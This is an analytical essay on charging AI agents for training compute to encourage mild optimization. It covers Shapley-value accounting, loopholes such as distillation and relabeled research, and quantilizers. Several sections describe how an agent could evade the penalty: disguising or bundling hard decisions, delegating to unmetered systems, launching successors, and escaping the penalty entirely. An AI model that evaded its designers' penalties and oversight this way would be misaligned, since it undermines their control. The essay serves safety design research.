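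A policy that makes several decisions well may need more compute than the hardest of them needs alone, because later training sometimes makes a policy worse at things it could already do, and preventing this takes extra work. Suppose an easy decision needs 100,000 units alone, a hard one needs 1,000,000 alone, and a policy that makes both well needs 1,050,000. If the easy decision joins first, it adds 100,000 and the hard one adds 950,000. If the hard decision joins first, it adds 1,000,000 and the easy one adds 50,000. The averages are 75,000 for the easy decision and 975,000 for the hard one, so each charge includes half of the extra 50,000. The Shapley value can still be computed, but not with the runway formula, and someone has to measure how the decisions interfere with one another.

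### Dividing the hardware behind a cloud

*Fair-CO2* (Han, Kakadia and colleagues, 2025) applies the Shapley value to the carbon emitted in making servers. This case is closer to training because the carbon is emitted before anyone uses the servers. A data center needs enough servers for its busiest moment, so the cost of a set of time periods is its highest peak in demand, which is the runway form again. If three equally long periods had steady demands of 300, 500 and 1,000 servers, their Shapley values would be in the ratio 1:2:7, the same as for decisions A, B and C.

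Han and colleagues use these values as relative rates per unit of use, and scale the rates so that the charges add up to the total. A busy period therefore has a higher rate applied to more use. In the three-period example, the busiest period would carry 84% of the carbon, compared with 70% under the Shapley value itself. They then divide each period into shorter ones in the same way, from 30 days down to five minutes. This took 27 seconds on one processor core for a record of about 2 million virtual machines, whereas an exact calculation for individual machines would be infeasible.

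In 10,000 simulated schedules of at most 22 workloads, the method's charges to individual workloads differed from the exact Shapley values by 19% on average, compared with 80% for the usual practice of charging by the hardware a workload reserves and for how long. For the workload that each method charged least accurately, the errors were 55% and 279%, respectively. The method is a large improvement, but individual charges can still be far from the exact values.

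Han and colleagues first spread a server's carbon evenly over its life and apply the Shapley value only within each month, because dividing the whole lifetime's carbon by demand would require knowing demand until the server is retired. Doing the same for training would bring back much of the problem with averages. Suppose the running example lasts ten months, with 100 decisions and 100,000 units of training assigned to each month. In a month with no hard decisions, each easy decision would be charged 1,000 units, ten times its charge if the Shapley value were applied over the policy's whole life.

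Forecasts can help over shorter periods. Han and colleagues used 21 days of demand data to predict the next nine days, and the resulting rates were off by 2.3% on average and 15.7% at worst. But data-center demand follows regular patterns, and a new model has no usage history from which to forecast its lifetime use.

### Which decisions need the full training?

Charging a policy's decisions this way requires the designers to forecast how many hard decisions it will make, which is more difficult than forecasting its total uses. If only 50 of the 1,000 decisions turn out to be hard, each hard one should carry 18,100 units instead of 9,100. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* suggests that a provider could quote a price in advance and settle the bill afterward, and that a continuous service could treat each stretch of time separately, taking the server's starting state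 as given. Settling the bill afterward comes too late to influence an agent. Treating each stretch separately would charge nothing for training, because the finished training would also be taken as given.

The designers could instead fix the rates in advance, at 100 units for any decision and 9,000 more for a hard one. The agent would know its charges, and making pointless hard decisions would only increase them. But bundling decisions would reduce the charges even for an agent that was the only one using the policy. Ten hard decisions presented as one would be charged 9,100 units instead of 91,000, and the rest would not be charged to anyone else.

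A developer also has to find out which decisions are hard, for example by running saved checkpoints on the same situation to find the earliest one that does as well as the final policy. If performance only ever improves with training, a binary search over 20 checkpoints takes at most five runs. Checkpoints from a long run probably make decisions look harder than they are, because a developer with a tenth of the compute would have chosen a smaller network and a training schedule to match. Smaller models trained separately avoid this problem but cover fewer levels of compute. With gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, a developer could tell only whether a decision needs more training than the smaller model had.

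The tests should take into account the agent's action as well as the situation. Suppose a policy with 100,000 units of training would have found a sensible plan, but finding an extreme plan that exploits a flaw in the objective takes the full million. If the charge depends on the action, it is 100 units for the sensible plan and 9,100 for the extreme one. If it depends only on how difficult the situation is, it is the same for both plans and gives the agent no reason to prefer the sensible one.

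Because hard decisions are few, it matters more when these tests label easy decisions as hard than when they label hard decisions as easy. If they label a tenth of the easy decisions as hard, 190 decisions share the last section and the charge on each falls to about 4,837. If they label a tenth of the hard decisions as easy, the charge on the other 90 rises only to 10,100.

Agents also have a reason to make hard decisions look easy, since each success lowers the charge by 9,000 units. An agent could do this by giving a yes-or-no answer. Approving the right loan may take excellent judgment, but a poorly trained policy will give the same answer about half the time, so the designers would have to test many similar cases instead of one. In a long plan, an agent could write out the difficult parts of its reasoning first and submit each later step as a separate decision. An early checkpoint given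 that reasoning would complete those steps easily. To prevent this, the designers would have to give the checkpoint the original situation without anything the agent has added.

If an agent is the policy's only user, disguising some of its hard decisions does not reduce its total charge. If it disguises 99 of the 100, the remaining one still needs the full training and would be charged 900,100 units. Disguising all 100 lowers the total to 100,000. If the agent shares the policy, each decision it disguises shifts part of its charge to other users.

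### Do the axioms make the division fair?

Han and colleagues call the Shapley value the "ground truth" for dividing carbon, and the StepSplit paper calls it the fair split. Their error figures measure how closely a method matches the Shapley value, but GPU runs can't establish whether the Shapley value itself is fair.

The case for the Shapley value is strongest in runway problems, where several arguments lead to it. *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees* (Dubey, 1982) derives it from properties that seem natural for runways instead of from the general axioms. Thomson reports a result that needs only two conditions. Users with equal needs must be charged equally, and a user's charge must not depend on the cost of anything beyond what that user needs. The second condition is useful in a penalty because each easy decision is still charged 100 if the developer extends training to 10,000,000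 units for the sake of the hard decisions.

There are respectable arguments for other rules too. Thomson describes several that never charge a group more than it would have cost on its own. They give the following results in the running example.

| What the rule aims for | Each easy decision | Each hard decision |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value: equal shares of each section | 100 | 9,100 |
| Charges as equal as possible | 111 | 9,000 |
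| Savings, compared with going alone, as equal as possible | 0 | 10,000 |
| Every group as far as possible from being overcharged | 111 | 9,001 |

Any rule that treats like decisions alike and respects the same limit charges a hard decision between 9,000 and 10,000 units. The choice among these rules therefore matters much less than the choice of V, which alone can change the charge from 9,100 to 1,000 or to zero. The choice of participants also matters. In StepSplit, a user with ten requests in a step is charged ten shares of the step's common energy, but would be charged only one if the participants were users rather than requests.

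The symmetry axiom can also be wrong for this purpose. Thomson points out that ranchers who need the same length of ditch may irrigate very different areas of land, which could justify unequal charges. Similarly, the Shapley value charges two decisions equally if they need the same training, even if one affects a single person and the other affects a million.

Unlike an airline that pays too much for a runway and might build its own, a decision has no interests and cannot leave, so an unfair charge wrongs nobody unless different people's agents share the policy. If they do, the axioms help settle how much compute to charge to each user's agent. With a single agent, two properties are still useful for their effect on the agent's incentives. The zero-element axiom exempts decisions that needed no training, and later training doesn't change the charges for easy decisions. A designer could adopt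 both properties without claiming that the result is fair.

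## How can computation be kept out of the account?

Shapley values, averages and charges traced by stage can account only for training compute that someone has recorded. If the records for the running example show 100,000 units instead of 1,000,000, the average charge per decision falls from 1,000 to 100, although the policy is unchanged. No rule for dividing the smaller total can recover the missing 900,000 units.

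Developers and agents can keep computation out of the total in at least six ways.

| Move | What changes hands | Record that would reveal it | What counting it would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out answers before the meter starts | A stored table of answers | Compute logs from before deployment | Starting the meter when work on the table starts |
| Copying a trained model | The model's answers | The model provider's query logs | Adding some or all of the copied model's training |
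| Buying answers | Money and answers | Invoices | Estimating the seller's compute |
| Delegating during a decision | A task and its result | Network traffic and the other system's usage logs | Metering the other system and charging for its training |
| Building a successor | Control of the task | New processes, copied weights and training jobs | A penalty that follows whatever the agent builds |
| Relabeling training as research or maintenance | Nothing | The data center's measured total | Rules on what counts, checked against that total |

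### Free precomputation in cryptography

Cryptographers have long dealt with answers computed in advance. A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key, and an attacker with no better method can try every key. With N possible keys, this search takes up to N operations and almost no memory. The attacker can instead scramble one fixed message under every key beforehand and store the results. If the victim later scrambles that same message, the attacker can find the key with a single lookup, but the table takes up N words of memory.

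Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, found a method between these extremes. The attacker builds chains of keys, in which scrambling the fixed message under one key determines the next, and stores only the two ends of each chain. The missing keys can be recalculated when needed. A table of m chains, each t steps long, covers about m × t keys but takes only m words to store and about t operations to search. Longer or more numerous chains overlap too much once mt² exceeds N, so Hellman sets mt² = N. Each table then covers about one key in t, and the attacker needs about t tables. In total,

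memory = m × t, and time = t², where mt² = N.

Setting both m and t to the cube root of N makes memory and time each N^(2/3). For a cipher with 1,000,000 keys, that means 10,000 words of memory and 10,000 operations to find a key, leaving aside constant factors and occasional failures. But building the tables takes about 1,000,000 operations, as many as trying every key. Hellman leaves these operations out of the formula because the attacker can do them at leisure.

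He did check that the work was feasible. For the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher with about 7 × 10¹⁶ keys, he described a machine costing about $4 million that would spend a year on precomputation and then find 100 keys a day. Over five years, each key would cost about $25, compared with $5,000 for exhaustive search. If the attacker had only one key a day to find, each would cost about $2,500. The cost per key therefore depends on how many keys the attacker expects to find, just as the training compute charged to each decision of a trained policy depends on how many decisions the policy is expected to make.

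Leaving out precomputation can also distort a definition. By the standard definition, a system offers 2¹²⁸ security if every attack likely to succeed takes more than 2¹²⁸ steps. This counts the steps needed to run an attack, but not those needed to find it. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, give strong evidence that attacks well below 2¹²⁸ steps exist against four widely used systems. These systems therefore don't meet the definition, even though users are in no danger because finding and using these attacks would take far more work than using ordinary ones.

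The error also varies between systems. By their analysis, free precomputation reduces the computation an attack needs, dividing its exponent by 1.5 for elliptic-curve systems but only by 1.16 for RSA. An exponent of 120 would fall to 80 for elliptic curves and to about 103 for RSA, so no single correction could fix both estimates. Raising λ in an effort penalty fails for a similar reason, because policies differ in how much of their computation was done beforehand.

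Bernstein and Lange recommend two repairs. One is to measure an attack by chip area multiplied by running time, so that a large table's size counts even when the work of building it doesn't. If each word of memory counts as one unit of area, the attack using tables on the million-key cipher scores 10,000 × 10,000 = 100,000,000 per key, compared with 1,000,000 for exhaustive search with a single word. The other repair, constructivity, counts how hard the attack is to find. Koblitz and Menezes (2013), in *Another look at non-uniformity*, also object to basing practical security arguments on a model that gives attackers such help without counting the work needed to produce it.

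Charging a policy for area would count the memory that holds its network. But a network with random parameters takes up as much memory as a trained one of the same size. Distinguishing the two requires measuring what it took to find the parameters.

### What precomputation cost in Logjam

Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, measured both kinds of cost in a study of an attack they named Logjam. The study concerned a common method by which two computers agree on a secret key. The method uses a large prime number, many servers shared the same prime, and most of the work of breaking an exchange depends only on that prime. For 512-bit primes, an outdated size that some servers still accepted, the costs were as follows. (A core-hour is one processor core running for an hour.)

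| Work | Computation | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Once for each prime | 7,600 + 21,400 + 60,000 = 89,000 core-hours | A little over a week |
| For each target after that | About 10 core-minutes | A median of 70 seconds |

For a single target, counting only the work done after the precomputation would capture about one part in 534,000 of the total. About 564,000 servers with certificates that browsers trust used the most common prime. If each server were one target, dividing the precomputation equally among them would add about 9.5 core-minutes per target, nearly doubling the computation counted for each.

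Adrian and colleagues deliberately did more one-time work than necessary, partly to make each later computation faster. A developer makes the same trade-off by training a policy for longer. Mathematical cryptographers already knew that one precomputation could be reused for many targets, but Adrian and colleagues thought that people who deploy cryptographic systems had overlooked this.

### Copying a trained model

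A student model trained by distillation gains what its teacher learned, but its account can leave out the teacher's training. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call this the "distillation loophole". Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a language model that learned partly from the more powerful DeepSeek-R1. V3's widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of R1. They would count everything the developer spent to produce the final system, including what it spent on any teachers.

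EU rules are narrower. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which computation to count. According to Casper and colleagues, a draft counted the training of teacher models, but the final version exempts it. Developers must still count the computation used to generate private training data, including answers they discard. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. It also makes sense for an effort penalty to count all 100, because picking the best 10 is a search.

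Suppose the policy in the running example becomes a teacher. Writing answers for a student takes 50,000 units, training the student takes 100,000, and those answers are a tenth of everything the teacher will ever write.

| What the account includes | Student's training compute |
|---|---|
| Only the student's own training | 100,000 |
| Also writing the answers (European Commission) | 150,000 |
| Also a tenth of the teacher's training, as in embodied energy | 250,000 |
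| Also all of the teacher's training (Casper and colleagues) | 1,150,000 |

The Commission's figure falls back to 100,000 if the developer publishes the answers, because developers do not have to count the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. The Commission reasons that such data may be indistinguishable from other public data.

When a model trains on a public dataset that other models wrote, a count of its training tokens leaves out the computation used to write the data. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs, describes a public dataset of almost 80 billion tokens that language models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Models trained on it came within five points of Qwen3-0.6B, a small competitor, on multiple-choice tests, although the models they were compared with had trained on 80 to 700 times more tokens. The model that wrote the dataset's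 questions had 12 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as the main model trained on the dataset, and had itself learned from a leading model's output.

A charge per nat of KL divergence is harder to avoid by copying a teacher policy, because a student that makes the same choices as its teacher gets the same charge.

### Buying, delegating and building successors

When a developer buys answers, the invoice shows the price but usually not how much computation the seller used. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating the computation from market prices. They also recommend separate limits on cost and compute, because machine-written answers use a lot of computation but are cheap compared with answers from people, which use none. If only compute were limited, a developer could stay under the limit by hiring people.

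An agent can also hand a task to another system while making a decision. Suppose writing the request takes 5 units and the other system uses 1,000 to answer it. Counting only the agent's own computation gives 5 units. A full account would add the 1,000 units and a charge for the other system's training, and would do the same for any system that one delegated to.

A successor is harder to track because it can keep working after the agent has stopped. Suppose an agent uses 2,000 units of compute to write and launch a successor program, which then makes 1,000 decisions at 250 units each. The agent's meter would show 2,000 units instead of 252,000. If the objective penalizes only the agent's own thinking, the agent has no reason to give the successor the same penalty.

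*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* points out that it is difficult to write a penalty that covers an agent's delegates and successors without also covering all future human thinking. If the penalty included the thinking of everyone the agent influences, an agent that wrote a textbook would be charged for the thinking of every student who studied it. The agent could then lower its penalty by giving people less to think about, which its designers would not want.

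### Relabeling the work

A developer can take 900,000 of the million units out of the account just by recording them as research. The European Commission lets developers leave out computation that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research that leads to better training techniques. Without an exemption like this, each model's account could include much of the research that came before it. But a generous reading of the exemption could remove most of the total for Olmo 3, since development took 82% of its GPU-hours. A developer could also leave out 50,000 units of further training after release by calling it maintenance.

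Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that the count doesn't discourage safety testing. They recognize that developers may present other work as safety work, and would require an itemized report that auditors can check.

An independent total of the developer's compute use would help the auditors. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud providers estimate how much compute each customer uses on a cluster. That total is an upper limit on what any single job used, even if the provider doesn't know what the work was for. If the provider measured 1,000,000 units and the developer declared 100,000 as training, the auditor would know that the other 900,000 need an explanation. This works less well if the developer spreads the work over several providers, because someone has to combine their figures. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection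 of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* lists undeclared training runs among the difficulties of checking compute.

### Can a flawed penalty protect itself?

No designer is likely to block every way of keeping computation out of the account, but *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* suggests that a flawed penalty may still discourage an agent from looking for one. Suppose the agent could escape the penalty, and score extremely well, by delegating its thinking to an unmetered machine. Until it escapes, it is penalized for thinking, so it takes the first action it finds that is good enough. If most good-enough actions leave the penalty in place, the agent will probably settle for one of them.

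We can test this on the ticket machine by making the top 1% of tickets escapes instead of misprints. The untrained player's chance of cashing in an escape is the same as it was for a misprint, for example 5% per game at a price of 0.02 and 1.25% at 0.32. Raising the price lowers this chance, but can't bring it below 1% while she still plays, because even a player who accepts her first ticket draws an escape one time in a hundred.

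The post also raises a serious objection. One complete escape removes the penalty, and with it the mildness that made further escapes unlikely. If the chance of escape is p at every step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one escape in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The chance within 100 steps is about 63% at p = 1% and over 99% at p = 5%. To keep it below 1%, the designers would need a p of about 0.01%.

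Partial escapes can build on one another. Suppose each escape ticket only halves the price of later tickets. Starting at a price of 0.02, the player needs 20 games on average to cash in her first escape ticket. The lower price makes her search for longer, so the second takes about 14 games, the third 10, and the ninth just over one. After these nine escapes, which take about 65 games on average, she searches for so long that every ticket she cashes in is an escape. If the price had stayed at 0.02, nine escapes would have taken 180 games.

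The 63% figure is right only if the steps are independent. If the 1% instead reflects doubt about whether any escape exists in the agent's surroundings, the chance may stay near 1% however many steps the agent takes. Designers can also limit the number of steps. The post's author doesn't expect a simple version of the penalty to produce stable mildness, and mentions such a limit as one possible remedy, along with a very low chance of escape or some additional safeguard.

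Training weakens the argument further, because the protection depends on penalizing search at run time. The trained player can go straight to an escape with one ticket. If she learned where the escapes are during training, the run-time penalty did nothing to discourage the search that found them.

### Where should the tracing stop?

Counting everything would close every gap but include too much. The policy learned from text, people wrote the text using earlier discoveries, and evolution produced their brains. Nobody can measure all of this, and adding it would seldom help. The search program that competes with the policy also depends on evolution, so adding a billion units to both would leave the difference between them unchanged, as any flat charge would. A limit on the charge for each decision would work less well, because it would have to forbid both options or be so high that the difference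 between them hardly mattered.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building superintelligence, counts every digital computation whose result could have changed an AI's output, including the training of every network involved. It stops tracing back where a person significantly changed the input. This leaves out human thought and evolution, but it assigns all of T to every decision, as emergy would. Developers could also abuse the stopping rule. If contractors rewrote a teacher's answers before a student learned from them, the developer could claim that the count should stop at the contractors, even if the rewrites kept all of the teacher's ideas.

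Casper and colleagues exclude the compute used to make open resources that already existed, because records of how they were made are often poor and anyone can use them without effort. They suggest an exception for resources that the same developer released shortly before, for example within six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-trained model and then continue training it without counting the earlier compute. The European Commission avoids that problem by counting the compute used to train any weights a developer reuses.

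Exempting open models makes sense for a regulator who wants to know what a developer has added to publicly available technology. It makes less sense for an effort penalty, since an agent built on an open model relies on all of that model's training when it acts.

Another rule is to stop when the remaining amount is small. Suppose every model in a long line took 1,000,000 units to train and passed a tenth of its total on to the next. The latest model's account would be

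1,000,000 × (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …) = about 1,111,000 units.

Stopping at the model's immediate teacher would give 1,100,000 units and miss only 1%. If each model instead passed on its whole total, the account would reach 10,000,000 units after ten generations and keep growing with every new model. Dividing a teacher's training among its students therefore makes the stopping point much less important. But the developer has to know how much text the teacher will write in total, and producing text that nobody uses can lower every student's share.

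## Would charging for training make an agent optimize mildly?

Suppose the records are complete and T is known. Designers still have to choose which decision the penalty will apply to.

| Choice the penalty applies to | What it can change | What someone has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| How much to train | The size and ability of the policy | T and a forecast of total run-time compute |
| Whether to use the policy | Whether the agent uses it, runs a search program or stops | One charge per use |
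| Which action to take | The action | A charge for each available action |

### Before training, the total is enough

When a developer is choosing how much to train, the penalty can be

λ × (T + the run-time compute of all decisions).

Nobody has to divide T, because the developer is comparing whole plans, each with its own amount of training and use.

Language-model developers already face a version of this problem. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, look for the model that reaches a given quality with the least compute over its lifetime. A model with N parameters takes about 6N operations for each token it trains on and 2N for each token it reads or writes in use, so they minimize

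6N × (training tokens) + 2N × (tokens in use).

They compare the result with the Chinchilla rule, which gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute without counting the compute needed to run it. Suppose the rule gives a model with 30 billion parameters, and the developer expects it to process 10 trillion tokens in use. A model with 13.6 billion parameters, trained on 2.84 times as much text, would be just as good. It takes about 29% more compute to train and 55% less to run, so total compute falls by 28%.

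A penalty on run-time compute alone would push this much further. In the formula that Sardana and colleagues use, the model's prediction error is

E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. More data shrinks the last term, so a smaller network can reach the same error. With their constants, a model with 4 billion parameters could match the 30-billion one if it trained on roughly 400 times as much text, which would take 50 to 60 times the training compute. The run-time penalty would still favor it, because it runs on less than a third of the compute of the 13.6-billion model. As the size approaches 3 billion, the text required grows without limit.

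These figures go far beyond the evidence. The 4-billion model would need well over 100,000 tokens per parameter, but Sardana and colleagues trained their smallest network on only up to 10,000. They found no point where more data stopped helping, though very long runs improved more slowly than the usual formula predicts.

A penalty on total compute requires a forecast of use, but it still works reasonably well when the forecast is bad. Under the earlier trade-off T × r = 1,000,000,000, a developer who expects 1,000 decisions trains with 1,000,000 units. If the policy makes 4,000 decisions instead, total compute is 5,000,000 units, 25% more than the 4,000,000 under the best plan for 4,000 decisions. By contrast, an average charge based on the same forecast would be four times too high.

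Saving compute doesn't necessarily make an agent optimize mildly, however. Sardana and colleagues hold quality fixed, so their method produces an equally capable model with less compute. The penalty restrains optimization only if the developer will accept a less capable model. In the running example, with the 100 hard decisions worth 5,000 each as before, the developer stops at 100,000 units, and the policy never learns to find a plan that requires the full million. With 200 hard decisions, the extra training is worth more than its penalty, so the developer uses the full million, and every action the policy takes afterward draws on all of that training.

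This penalty also has to constrain the developer, because a term in the deployed agent's objective can't change how much training the agent has already received.

### After training

Adding a flat training charge to each use of a policy can make an agent switch to a search program, which may waste compute because the policy is already trained. The charge can also make the agent stop. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* points out that an agent under a compute penalty may reach a stage where the penalty for any further work exceeds the gain, and that its best option could then include turning itself off. The training charge would make the agent reach that stage sooner.

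When the agent chooses among actions, only a charge that differs between them, or a limit, can favor the milder one. Both require a way to divide T.

The best use of a division is probably to limit single decisions. Suppose designers forbid any decision charged with more than 5,000 units of training. If the charge depends on the action, a sensible plan might carry 100 units and an extreme one 9,100, so the rule would forbid only the extreme plan. An average charge of 1,000 would permit both. The charges don't have to add up to T for this purpose, but the extreme plan's charge does have to be higher than the sensible plan's.

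Dividing training compute among decisions also helps to compare a trained agent with one that searches. At the ticket machine, an untrained player needs 100 tickets on average to draw a number above 0.99, while the trained player needs only one. Counting her one ticket as 100 makes her look far less restrained than an untrained player who stops after five. Under the replacement cost, her ticket counts as 100 however many games she plays.

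When separate agents share a budget, the training charge may need to be divided among them. Suppose a company allows its agents 2,000,000 units in total, and five of them use one policy that took 1,000,000 units to train. Charging the whole of T to each agent would total 5,000,000 units and exhaust the budget before any of them acted. Charging each a fifth of T leaves 1,000,000 units for run-time compute. It matters here that the charges add up to T, as it does when one company bills another.

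### Does compute measure optimization pressure?

All of this assumes that more compute means more optimization, and OpenAI's recent models don't fit that assumption neatly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

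This is because of how OpenAI used the compute. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, and post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, shapes how it answers. Most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that with the methods behind reasoning models, a developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training matches the performance that previously took $200 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure is rough because the data are limited and it varies between benchmarks.

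Epoch AI also judges that tripling post-training had become at least as useful as tripling pre-training. In the illustration, spending $4 million more on post-training was therefore worth at least as much as spending $400 million more on pre-training. A charge per unit of compute would count the post-training increase as a hundredth of the pre-training increase. This is a bad error for a penalty on optimization, because post-training includes reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for getting high scores.

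The comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. That spending covers all of OpenAI's research, however, so it cannot show how much compute went into each model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. If T includes experiments that compare designs, as it should, GPT-5 may carry the larger charge. Compute might then rank the two models correctly, but only under the wider system boundary.

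Better algorithms cause a slower drift. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability is

C = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the gain from more compute and b rises as algorithms improve. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family share a training method, and found an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

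e^(0.297/0.168) = about 6.

The estimate is very uncertain. One Llama family gives a factor of 4, another gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues got a factor of 9, with a range of 3 to 40, when they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models. They also assumed that progress is equally fast at every scale of training, but lacked the data to test this.

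Under the central estimate, a developer in the running example could train an equally capable policy a year later with about 170,000 units. The average charge would fall from 1,000 units per decision to 170, although the new policy would be no milder. Designers could raise λ every year to compensate, but they would not know from this evidence whether to leave it unchanged or multiply it by 50. A fixed cap on training compute would also become less restrictive. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability would still rise by about 0.3 points a year with no increase in compute, which is over half the 0.56-point gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

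Training can also make a policy more capable without adding optimization pressure, for example by teaching it facts or making it better at imitating people. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* argues that extra compute makes an amortized optimizer a more accurate model of its dataset. If the dataset gives little weight to unsafe outcomes, more training should make the policy safer, and the main remaining risk is that it generalizes wrongly to new situations. A charge on T would discourage this training as much as it discourages training on misprints.

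Compute is a reasonable proxy when designers compare policies trained by the same method on the same kind of data, but across methods and years it can be off by a factor of ten or more.

### Safety training would be charged as effort

Developers also use training to teach a policy to refuse dangerous requests or to prefer sensible plans to extreme ones. If this training takes 50,000 units of compute, a penalty on total compute rewards the developer for skipping it.

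A penalty proportional to KL divergence can do worse, because it penalizes the agent for refusing. Suppose the reference policy refuses a dangerous request one time in ten, and the safety-trained policy always refuses. The divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and the agent could lower its penalty by sometimes complying. Designers can avoid this by using the safety-trained network as the reference, so that the penalty applies only to later changes.

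For charges in units of compute, the obvious remedy is to exempt safety work, as Casper and colleagues propose, but developers could abuse the exemption. A single round of reinforcement learning can reward a model both for solving problems and for refusing dangerous requests, and a developer could label all of it safety work. Auditors could require separate runs and test the policy before and after each exempt one. If its scores on ordinary tasks rose sharply, some or all of that run's compute would be charged. This would catch crude relabeling, but real safety training may also raise those scores, for example by making a model follow instructions more closely.

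### Little effort can do great harm

A short command can delete a database, and a policy needs very little training to produce that command. Charging for computation will therefore not stop an agent from doing damage that is easy to do.

The ticket machine example shows which harms an effort penalty can reduce. When the misprints are the top 1% of tickets, a player who searches less cashes in fewer of them. If the misprints were instead spread evenly over all the numbers, every player would cash in a misprint 1% of the time, however large the penalty and however much she had practiced. The penalty therefore reduces harm from flaws that an agent finds by pushing for high scores. For other harms, designers need to restrict what the agent can do, such as by denying it permission to delete anything.

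### Charging for training favors search

Under the earlier trade-off, a penalty on total compute leads a developer who expects 10 decisions instead of 1,000 to cut training from 1,000,000 units to 100,000. Each decision then uses 10,000 units at run time instead of 1,000, so the penalty makes the policy search ten times as hard on each one. Counting training more heavily has a similar effect. If each unit of training counted four times, the best plan for 1,000 decisions would halve the training and double the run-time compute.

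This could be a bad exchange if amortized optimizers are the safer kind. According to *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, they are likely to be less prone to sudden jumps in capability, and developers could in theory characterize their behavior in new situations before deployment. On the other hand, a run-time penalty can restrain search at run time. Of the two players, only the untrained one responds to the price of tickets. The two kinds of optimizer are also hard to separate, because training can strengthen step-by-step reasoning in language models, which the essay describes as a basic form of direct optimization.

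Separate budgets for training and run-time compute would stop a developer from shifting work between the two. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, study limits of this form,

6ND ≤ training budget, and 2Nk ≤ run-time budget,

where k is the number of answers the model may try. With a run-time budget equal to one pass through a 70-billion-parameter network, a network of 1 billion parameters gets 70 tries. Roberts and colleagues fitted two different formulas to 106 small models, and both recommended much smaller networks than the Chinchilla rule, trained on far more text and sampled repeatedly. (They measured pass@k, which leaves out the work of recognizing the right answer.) Both budgets hold, but the developer still ends up with a policy that tries many answers and keeps one. To limit search itself, designers would have to cap k as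 well.

Another reply is to measure the charge but keep it out of the agent's objective. An operator could record the charge for each decision and have a person review any decision charged more than 5,000 units. The agent would then have no penalty to reduce by bundling or padding, unless later training punished it for having decisions sent to review.

Recording the charge without penalizing the agent for it also avoids a side effect that *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* describes. In practice, a compute penalty covers both deciding on an action and carrying it out, so it favors actions that are quick to execute as well as shorter deliberation. If designers need a high penalty to get the mildness they want, the agent may also neglect useful but laborious work. But a recorded charge doesn't make the agent any milder, so safety depends on the reviewers.

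### Mildness without counting compute

Designers can also limit optimization directly. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes Jessica Taylor's proposal for an agent called a quantilizer. The designers supply a distribution of actions they trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The agent ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top tenth, or some other top share.

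Each action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, and the agent never chooses the rest. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times what it would be if the agent imitated the distribution. For the top hundredth, the limit is a hundred times. These limits hold even if the designers cannot say which actions are harmful.

At a price of 0.02, the untrained player at the ticket machine is already a quantilizer, because she accepts the first ticket worth at least 0.8, which amounts to picking at random from the top fifth. The price makes her mild because she draws tickets at random, so it has no such effect on the trained player, who doesn't. If the designers instead required the trained player to pick at random from the top fifth, she would cash in 0.90 on average and a misprint 5% of the time, exactly like the untrained player, no matter how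 much she had practiced.

Quantilizing doesn't necessarily take less compute than ordinary optimization. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to problems with many steps. It gives an efficient algorithm for finding the mild policy and concludes that this is "not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization". Two agents could therefore use similar amounts of compute even if only one of them is mild.

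A limit on compute can still give the same guarantee if it limits how many actions the agent can draw from the trusted distribution. If the agent draws ten and takes the best, an action of rank u becomes 10u⁹ times as likely as before, as with best-of-n sampling earlier, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely. But this works only if the agent draws its candidates from that distribution, because a policy that has learned where the extreme actions are can choose one on its first draw.

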